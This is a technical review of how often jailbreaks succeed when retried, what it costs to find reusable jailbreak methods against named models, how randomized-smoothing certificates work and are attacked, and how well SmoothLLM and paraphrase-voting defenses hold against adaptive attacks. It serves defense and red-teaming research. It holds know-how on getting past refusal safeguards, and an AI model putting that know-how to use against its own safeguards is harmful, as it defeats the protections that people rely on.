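Llama and Gemma differ most in how they resist requests. For a typical request on Llama, a perfect rewording would succeed about 63% of the time, but a rewording with an average extra barrier succeeds only 0.05% of the time. On Gemma, the figures are 7% and 4.6%. Repeating one rewording many times would therefore be a poor guide to Llama's refusals but a reasonable guide to Gemma's.

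The numbers can't be used to rank the models by safety because Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations separately for each model, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5%. Changing the strength on a single model changed all five numbers.

### The case against a fixed power law

In Biroli's model, log p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the share of requests still refused falls increasingly steeply on a log-log plot. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A defender who measures the exponent at 100 attempts and assumes it stays constant will overestimate how many requests are still refused after more attempts.

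Feng and colleagues' results are compatible with Biroli's account. Their rule has a constant exponent, and its prediction for 1,000 attempts was too low in nine of the twelve combinations they tested, too high in two and exact in one. Most of the errors were small, as expected under Biroli's account for a tenfold extrapolation. The disagreement between the rule and that account matters more over longer extrapolations.

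Biroli tested a longer range on the two Qwen Instruct models, using data from up to 100 rewordings per request to predict results for up to 10,000. Beyond the first 100, the predicted surviving share was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. But Biroli's fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 rewordings, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times as many as it took to measure 10,000 attempts directly. The method does need fewer rewordings, and the same data can predict success at other temperatures.

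A more serious limitation is that most of the alterations were random noise added to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outside attacker can't add. Biroli found the same general pattern when randomly changing the text given to one model, but did not test paraphrases. Nobody yet knows whether the five numbers would apply to an attacker who rewrites whole sentences.

Errors by the judge model also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a request that never produces a harmful answer has a 63% chance of appearing to have done so within 100 attempts. Biroli's data contained such errors. In a human check of 500 answers from one model, only 14% of the answers that the main judge had flagged were harmful, after weighting for how often each kind of answer occurred. Among 97 flagged answers to the 20 most resistant requests,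 only two were harmful. A stricter judge was right 79% of the time. With its labels, Biroli's model still predicted the longer range better than the Beta model did, but the success rates changed greatly. Feng and colleagues' two judges gave success rates of 97.6% and 88.0% for one attack on Llama at 1,000 attempts, so the share of requests that had not yet succeeded was five times as large with the second judge.

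### Random seeds and temperature

When an attacker resends a request unchanged, the answers vary more at a higher temperature. Across five random seeds, Larsen found that an average of 7.8% of harmful prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

More variation did not bring more harmful answers in Larsen's tests, where the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1. Larsen suggested that the answers may have become less coherent. Biroli's equation instead predicts that lowering the temperature T reduces an attacker's chance with an imperfect rewording, because it raises the barrier h/T. In the earlier example, halving the temperature reduces the chance from 5% to 1.8% for the better rewording and from 0.25% to 0.005% for the worse one, while a perfect rewording keeps its 13.5% chance. Biroli's measurements at five temperatures supported the equation, but they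 came from altered requests on a single model, whereas Larsen used unaltered requests on four. A lower temperature makes refusals more repeatable, but it is less clear how much it reduces an attacker's chances.

In Larsen's test, 13% of the combinations of prompt and model led to compliance at least once in 20 tries. In these cases, the median number of tries needed for a first success was two, though many of the cases may have been of little use to a dangerous attacker. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

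Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority label from three samples agrees with the majority from all 20 about 95% of the time. That is a sensible way to establish what a model usually does, but an attacker needs only one exception. If a model refuses a prompt 19 times in 20, the majority label is clearly a refusal, yet an attacker who tries the prompt 50 times would have about a 92% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

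If all n attempts fail, the defender can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n (the rule of three). Twenty refusals only show that this chance is probably below 15%. To rule out a chance above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the defender needs about 3,000 refusals in a row.

Simply repeating a request works much less often on recent commercial models than on Larsen's small ones. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 harmful requests to each of four models, repeating each request ten times with the same wording. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Safeguards outside Claude blocked every request before the model could answer. Ten tries per request are too few to rule out occasional successes.

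### What a successful search costs

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also estimated what it would cost to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The statistics differ from those in the models above, where the attacker starts again with each request, because a reusable method spreads the cost of one search over many requests.

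| Model | Estimated average cost of finding a reusable method |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 (none found) |

The lowest figures are the money spent on testing divided by the number of methods found. An attacker needs only one method but also has to confirm that it works reliably, and many of the methods found may be nearly identical. When Timm and colleagues allowed for this, the $24 figure rose to $206, but the order of the models stayed the same. The random search found no reusable method for biological weapons, even for the two weaker models.

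The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 candidate methods all fail, the success rate is probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker would have to test at least 333 candidates on average. At a success rate of three in 1,000, about a quarter of attackers would find a working method within their first 100 candidates. The two strongest models have the same figure because no candidate worked on either, so it can't be used to tell which is harder to break.

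FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the prices assume an attacker who already has its testing tools. Success also depends on skill. Random search produced a reusable method in 6.3% of tries on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini, while experts who chose the combinations themselves succeeded in 77% and 46%. The experts found no reusable method on the other two models. The estimates don't include the added cost if an operator notices the search and closes the attacker's account.

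Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt against them succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon it is 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it is 1.4% on chemical weapons. A defender can't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from these figures alone. After 100 independent attempts, the success rate on chemical weapons could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 5.7% to 99.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, depending on how much the chance of success varies between requests. Testing each request several times and publishing its number of successes would narrow these ranges considerably.

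These measures of cost and success leave out false refusals. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is meant to include them. It combines a test of refusals under common adversarial techniques with four public evaluations, so a model must also answer harmless requests to score well.

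## Randomized smoothing of image classifiers and the limits of its certificates

Thousands of refusals in a row don't rule out that some untried attack works. A certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that the decision cannot change within a stated distance of an input, no matter how many queries the attacker sends or how much they know about the system. Randomized smoothing is a widely used way to obtain certificates for large image classifiers. It replaces the decision on a single image with a vote over many noisy copies of that image. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how far an image can be altered with a guarantee that the result of the vote stays the same.

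### Voting over noisy copies

The method starts with any ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to every pixel value, records the label that f gives to the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c for which f(x + ε) = c is most probable

Here ε is Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically shifts a value by about half its range. This noise moves an ImageNet picture a Euclidean distance of about 194, hundreds of times as far as the changes smoothing can provably withstand. Very few noisy copies land in a small pocket of wrong labels near the original image, so the pocket has little effect on the vote.

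### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The distance is Euclidean: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

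R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker who stays within this radius could change one pixel value by 64% of its range, or every value in an ImageNet picture by about 0.4 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. If the vote were 99% to 1%, the radius would be 1.16. More noise also increases the radius for a given vote, but it usually makes the vote closer.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose there are only two labels. When the attacker changes the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the move costs the most votes when the base classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to it. Even then, after a move of length s, the original label keeps a share of

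Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ)

In the example, this share falls from 90% to 75% after a move of 0.3, to 61% after 0.5, and to 50% after 0.64, where the label can change. No other boundary with the same initial share would make it fall faster.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains a shorter proof, which shows that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. An image with a lopsided vote therefore can't be right next to the boundary.

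The theorem holds for any base classifier, however large the model or irregular its decision boundary. R is also the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same vote on x but a different winning label on the altered image.

If the base classifier's boundary is flat, smoothing changes none of its decisions, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing a linear spam filter with numerical features would therefore provide a certificate but no extra protection.

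### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. They assigned all the remaining probability to a single rival label, which simplifies the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the estimated value was not above one half, the procedure abstained. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1% per image.

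Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower estimate of p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the vote, estimates that certifying 50,000 pictures this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Labeling a picture without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie, even without changing the winning label.

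Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that receive both the correct label and a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier that labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3.0, they needed more noise, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

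### What the certificate covers

A certified radius of 0.64 means that every image within 0.64 of the certified image receives the same label, but that label may be wrong. If the base classifier mistakes a cat for a dog on 90% of noisy copies, "dog" gets the same radius as a correct label would. The certificate also applies to a single image, so a very similar-looking one might have no certificate. Some changes that a person would consider small also fall outside the radius. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel hardly affects its appearance but can change its pixel values by far more than 0.64 in total.

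A one-sided certificate is enough for a safety filter. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies only that an input flagged as unsafe stays flagged. However, smoothing prompts raises additional problems because Gaussian noise can't be added to words.

### Large changes that look small

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited the fact that an altered image can be far from the original in pixel values and still look similar. Gently darkening part of a picture, for example, changes many pixel values, but a viewer may barely notice. Their Shadow Attack puts no fixed limit on the size of the change. It adjusts the image to make as many noisy copies as possible receive a wrong label, while penalizing abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, large average shifts in any color, and changes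 that differ between the red, green and blue values.

The vote for the wrong label is then clear enough that the altered image receives its own certificate, which Ghiasi and colleagues call a spoofed certificate. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.13 and the altered one had 0.24. Both certificates are true. Two certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so the two images must be at least 0.37 apart, which puts the altered image outside the region that the first certificate covers.

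The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for their altered versions.

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. They tried ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. In any case, the radii of natural and altered images overlap too much for an operator to reliably identify the altered ones by radius.

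The attack found a mislabeled variant of every image on which the classifier had not abstained. A version that could only lighten or darken pixels, without changing their color, succeeded on 98.5% of these images. Both versions use the network's gradients, so they show that such variants exist but not that an outsider could find them with a reasonable number of queries. An unsmoothed classifier would probably also mislabel many of these variants. If so, smoothing left these errors in place rather than creating them, and its certificates made the wrong labels look trustworthy.

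### Regions that shrink

Smoothing can also create new errors. Suppose a classifier gives one label to a narrow strip of images and another label to everything else. If the strip is 1 unit wide and σ is 0.5, about 68% of the noisy copies of an image in the middle of the strip stay inside it, and the image keeps its label. If σ is 1, only 38% stay inside, so that image and all the others in the strip get the other label.

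This happens much sooner in high dimensions, where the noise moves in many directions at once. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a ball-shaped region of radius r disappears once

σ > r × √c / √d

where c is the number of labels and d the number of dimensions. This is a cautious bound, and their calculations show that the region can disappear at lower noise levels. With two labels and a radius of 1, a ball disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Regions that extend indefinitely in some directions can't disappear in this way, but narrow ones still recede, by an amount proportional to σ.

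Smoothing treats pockets of both labels alike. If this also held for a refusal boundary, smoothing would remove a small accepted pocket surrounded by refused prompts, as a defender would want. It would also remove a small refused pocket surrounded by accepted prompts, and if the prompts in that pocket were harmful, the defense would cause the model to accept them.

Mohapatra and colleagues found large differences between classes in real classifiers. The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for networks trained on noisy images.

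| Noise level σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, correctly labeled images | Average radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column counts mislabeled images as having a radius of zero. Over all images, the average radius stops growing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and by then the worst class has lost much of its accuracy. At σ = 1, the network recognized 22% of cats and 68% of ships. A developer who looked only at correctly labeled images would conclude that more noise is always better.

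Without training on noisy images, more than three-quarters of the classes in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had an accuracy of zero at σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues also calculated that any class whose region lies within the range of normal training images loses all its certificates at σ ≥ 0.708. Yet Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 1 labeled 44% of ImageNet images correctly, so training on noisy images must have extended many regions well beyond that range.

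Training on more noisy copies of each image did not fix the imbalance between classes. Using 25 copies instead of one raised the accuracy of the worst class from 46% to 52% at σ = 0.5, but using 50 lowered it to zero. The errors are concentrated in some classes, which an average over all classes would not show.

### Limits in high dimensions

The certificate also weakens when the defender measures changes by something other than Euclidean length. Many image attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel value, for instance to 5% of its range. Such an attack can still alter every value at once, so the Euclidean length of the change can be as much as 0.05 × √d. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so the length can reach about 19.4, which is about 30 times the radius of 0.64 in the worked example.

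To convert a Euclidean certificate into a limit on the change to each pixel value, the defender divides R by √d. A radius of 0.64 then covers changes of up to 2.9 units on the 0 to 255 scale for a small CIFAR-10 picture, but only 0.4 units for an ImageNet picture. Certifying a 5% change on ImageNet with a vote of 99% to 1% requires σ ≈ 8.3. Noise more than eight times as large as the full range of pixel values would leave little of the picture for the classifier to recognize.

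A different kind of noise wouldn't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a family of distances that add up the p-th powers of the changes and take the p-th root. Setting p to 2 gives Euclidean distance, and as p grows, the result approaches the largest single change. For any p above 2, and for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks with the number of dimensions at least as fast as

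1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Uniform noise, which makes every shift within a fixed range equally likely, does worse.

The formula keeps σ fixed as pictures grow, but classifiers can often tolerate more noise in larger pictures. Cohen and colleagues compared a picture 56 pixels wide with the same picture at 224 pixels. The larger version has 16 times as many pixels, and averaging each block of 16 reduces the noise to a quarter. A classifier might therefore tolerate four times the noise, which would cancel the fourfold increase in √d. The guarantee for a single pixel would then stay small but roughly constant as resolution increased.

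For Euclidean distance, Kumar and colleagues found no such dependence on dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) nevertheless cites a bound on the Euclidean radius in which a factor of 1/√d multiplies the distance within which a given share of the noise falls. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that distance grows in proportion to √d, so the two factors nearly cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ. The Euclidean radius therefore shrinks with dimension only if the defender also reduces the noise per pixel.

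### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certified radius also tells an attacker where not to look. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses this information in two stages:

1. From a correctly labeled image, take a step just longer than its certified radius, in the direction that most reduces the lead of the winning label. A shorter step couldn't change the label. Repeat from each new image, avoiding every region already certified for the correct label.
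2. After reaching a wrong label, use the certificate of the altered image. It guarantees that the label stays wrong within its radius, so the attacker can move almost that far back toward the original without losing the wrong label. Repeat until the steps become very small.

Cullen and colleagues report that this attack found the altered image with the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median change by more than 10%. The next table compares it with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that uses the network's gradients but not certificates. Each cell gives the figure for Cullen and colleagues' attack first, followed by the figure for projected gradient descent.

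| Data set and noise level | Success rate | Median change | Typical excess over the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the fairest comparison, because both attacks succeeded on nearly all images. On ImageNet, the new attack failed much more often, and the median covers only successes. If it failed mainly on the images that need large changes, its median would look too good. The last column partly corrects for this by comparing each change with the image's own certified radius. The advantage at σ = 1 is much smaller in that column.

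None of these attacks broke a certificate, since every altered image lay outside the certified radius. How far outside they lay also shows how cautious the certificates are. On CIFAR-10, the attack typically found a misclassified image at about 1.6 times the certified radius. The nearest such image must therefore lie between those two distances, so a defender shouldn't expect much safety beyond the radius.

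The attack requires far more access than a black-box attacker normally has. Cullen and colleagues assume that the attacker can calculate gradients through the smoothed classifier and knows σ at least approximately. Their experiments therefore don't show that certificates would help someone who sees only "refused" or "accepted".

An operator could still give away too much by publishing the radius, because a number can reveal much more than a yes-or-no decision. Hiding the radius isn't enough if the system publishes the vote shares, since anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. Cullen and colleagues recommend publishing only the label. Ordinary users would lose little, because a certificate doesn't show whether the label is right.

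### The gain inside the radius

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen since 2019. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised it from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 through adversarial training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore noisy pictures, to remove most of the noise from each copy before an existing classifier labels it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) also trains the classifier on the restoration errors most likely to mislead it.

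| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so their figure of 74% at a radius of 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The improvement over the 2022 result at that radius may be due to chance, but the improvement at 3.0 is probably real. At the noise level used for the two smaller radii, their classifier labeled 79% of unaltered pictures correctly, so about 94% of the correctly labeled pictures had a certified radius of at least 0.5.

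Part of the remaining trade-off comes from using the same noise level for every picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use one smoothed classifier to choose a noise level for each picture and a second to label it. They report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The original proof requires the same noise for a picture and its altered version, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some earlier methods with variable noise may violate this condition. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying the choice of noise as well as the label, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

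Developers can also get certificates without noise by building a network whose scores change by at most K per unit of distance, a property known as a Lipschitz bound. With two labels, if the sign of the score f(x) determines the label, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this certificate takes only one run of the network, and it doesn't have smoothing's 0.1% chance of error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. At a radius of 1, they improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing currently give the best results for Euclidean changes.

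These certificates obstruct a search within their radius. The Boundary Attack's typical result on an ordinary ResNet-50 corresponds to a distance of about 0.12, and HopSkipJump got within 0.84 after 20,000 queries. If a correctly labeled picture has a certified radius of 1, no number of queries will produce a wrong label at either distance. But an attacker who is allowed to change every pixel value by 5% can move the picture by up to 19.4, more than six times the largest radius in the table.

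## Smoothing refusals by voting over altered copies of a prompt

A developer can smooth a language model's refusals by altering the text of a prompt, instead of adding Gaussian noise, and taking a vote over the model's responses. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Later defenses paraphrase the copies, hide some of their words, or damage them and then repair them. Most of these methods don't change the model's weights, so an operator can add one to a finished system. They differ in what guarantees, if any, they provide against an attacker who rewords a request.

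### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM against attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request, usually a string of apparent nonsense that a computer search has found. The best-known attack of this kind, GCG, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two open models. But the suffixes were fragile, and changing a tenth of their characters could cut the success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM exploits this in three steps:

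1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The changes cover the whole prompt, because the operator can't tell whether it has a suffix or where one would begin.
2. Send every copy to the model and label each response as a refusal or an answer.
3. Follow the majority, and return one of the responses that agree with it.

GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 with more than six copies of the prompt, each with randomly replaced characters. Even two copies reduced it from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

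SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes readable, persuasive prompts. With ten copies and 5% of the characters changed, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 it fell from 76% to 12%, about sixfold, although the paper's text gives a 29-fold reduction. A language model can understand a prompt with a few typing errors, so the prompt often remains persuasive. Against GCG, a simple filter that rejects text with high perplexity did about as well as SmoothLLM. GCG's average success rate across four models was 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM.

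The typing errors also hurt ordinary users. When SmoothLLM changed 5% of the characters, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers per question, fell from 76.7% to between 55.1% and 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe the losses on two other tests as small. But on one of them, ToxiGen, the undefended models had little accuracy to lose, because they scored only 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing between two labels.

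Voting over ten copies also takes ten times as many model runs. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, so the attacker needs far more runs. But the attacker searches only once for each suffix, while the operator needs nine extra runs for every prompt, including the harmless ones. After about 28,000 prompts, the operator's extra runs outnumber the attacker's queries.

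### Isolated and wide gaps in an 11-copy vote

Suppose that an operator uses 11 copies and that the model refuses each altered copy independently with probability p. The vote ends in a refusal if the model refuses at least six copies, which has the probability

C(11,6) p⁶(1 − p)⁵ + C(11,7) p⁷(1 − p)⁴ + … + p¹¹

where C(11,6) is the number of ways to choose six copies out of 11.

| Chance that the model refuses one altered copy | Chance that the vote ends in a refusal |
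|---|---|
| 90% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 1.2% |

Voting strengthens whichever decision is more common among the altered copies. For example, an undefended model might always accept a harmful prompt but refuse 80% of its altered copies. The prompt then sits in an isolated gap in the model's refusals, and a vote over 11 copies refuses it 98.8% of the time. If the model refuses only 40% of the copies, the gap is wide, and the vote accepts the prompt 75% of the time. With a single altered copy, the prompt would be accepted 60% of the time, so the ten extra copies make a wide gap more reliable for the attacker.

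The vote can also open a gap. If the undefended model refuses a harmful prompt but accepts 60% of its altered copies, the vote will accept that prompt 75% of the time. This is the language-model version of the small refused pocket that smoothing can erase, and it creates a relocated gap if the accepted copies still carry the request. Likewise, if the model refuses 60% of the altered copies of a harmless question, the vote will refuse that question 75% of the time.

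An attacker can also resend a prompt to get a new set of altered copies and another vote. In the isolated gap, each vote has a 1.2% chance of accepting the prompt, so about 59 tries give even odds of success. With one altered copy instead of 11, three tries would give nearly even odds. The operator could prevent this by always altering the same prompt in the same way, but the attacker could then get new copies by making a trivial change to the prompt.

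### SmoothLLM's guarantee

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Suppose the whole prompt has m characters, the suffix has s, and SmoothLLM changes M characters in each copy. The chance that at least k of the changes fall in the suffix is

α = [C(s,k) C(m − s, M − k) + C(s,k+1) C(m − s, M − k − 1) + …] / C(m,M)

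if every replacement differs from the original character. (The formula in the SmoothLLM paper has C(M,i) where C(s,i) belongs, which gives far too small a number.) Under the assumption, α is also the chance that the model does not comply with one copy, so it takes the place of p in the vote.

For example, SmoothLLM might change 24 characters in each copy of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack suffix. If changing 6 characters of the suffix is enough to break the attack (k = 6), each copy has about a 97.8% chance of breaking it (α), and a vote over ten copies would almost never fail.

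Real suffixes don't fail so neatly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna weaken as more characters change. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. Some of that remainder may be labeling error. Robey and colleagues found that a model often answers a badly garbled prompt by remarking that it contains unrelated words, and some judges count this as a successful attack.

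Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. With ε = 5% in the example above, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. They recommend ten copies to stop at least 95% of attacks, but by their formula, three copies would stop 98.6%.

Both figures depend on every suffix being equally fragile. If one suffix in 20 survives every alteration and the other 19 survive none, the average survival rate is still 5%, but the vote stops only 95% of attacks, however many copies the operator uses.

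Unlike the image certificates, SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks already known to fail when the prompt is slightly altered. An attacker could therefore find a suffix that withstands more alteration without contradicting the proof.

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack by optimizing suffixes against a simplified, differentiable version of SmoothLLM. They found these suffixes no more effective than ones made for an undefended model, but the failure of an attack optimized against a simplified version is weak evidence that SmoothLLM itself is robust. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a stronger attack with full access to the defended system. It got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of 50 harmful requests, depending on the model, and past nearly every deterministic defense they tested on all 50 requests. They suspect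 that even the SmoothLLM figures are too low, because randomness can make an attack hard to find without removing it, as it did for the randomized image classifiers.

Other defenses share this weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%.

### Voting over paraphrases and summaries

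*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt, because random typing errors do little to a readable attack. The model corrects the spelling, changes the verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. The method then takes a majority vote over the responses, as SmoothLLM does. A summary can remove the invented story around a harmful request and leave the request exposed, while a spelling correction barely changes a harmless prompt.

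Because each rewrite suits different prompts, Ji and colleagues also trained a small network to choose among them. It learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and light corrections for harmless prompts. The table gives PAIR's success rate with prompts written against the undefended model, then with prompts written against the defended one. The last column for each model shows how often the model followed the requirements in harmless instructions.

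| Defense | Vicuna: existing attacks | Vicuna: adaptive attacks | Vicuna: instructions followed | GPT-3.5: existing attacks | GPT-3.5: adaptive attacks | GPT-3.5: instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 46.8% | 92% | 52% | 60.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 46% | 48% | 18.7% | 60% | 36% | 38.3% |
| Summaries only | 28% | 38% | 29.1% | 34% | 26% | 42.5% |
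| Rewrites chosen by the network | 20% | 34% | 44.2% | 28% | 20% | 58.7% |

The two kinds of attack start from different success rates, so each figure should be compared with the top row of its own column. On Vicuna, the network's choices left 20% of the existing attacks working but 45% of the adaptive ones (34 out of 76). On GPT-3.5, the shares were 30% and 38%. The vote helped against attacks designed to beat it, but on these two models it helped less than the usual test with existing attacks would suggest. Each rate rests on 50 harmful requests, so a difference of a few points means little.

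The network trained on PAIR prompts and on harmless instructions from the same collection that Ji and colleagues later used for testing, which may inflate its results. But it also did well on prompts it had not trained on. It cut the success rate of AutoDAN, another attack that produces readable prompts, from 100% to 26% on Vicuna, and the model's score on a second set of harmless prompts fell only from 86.9% to 84.4%.

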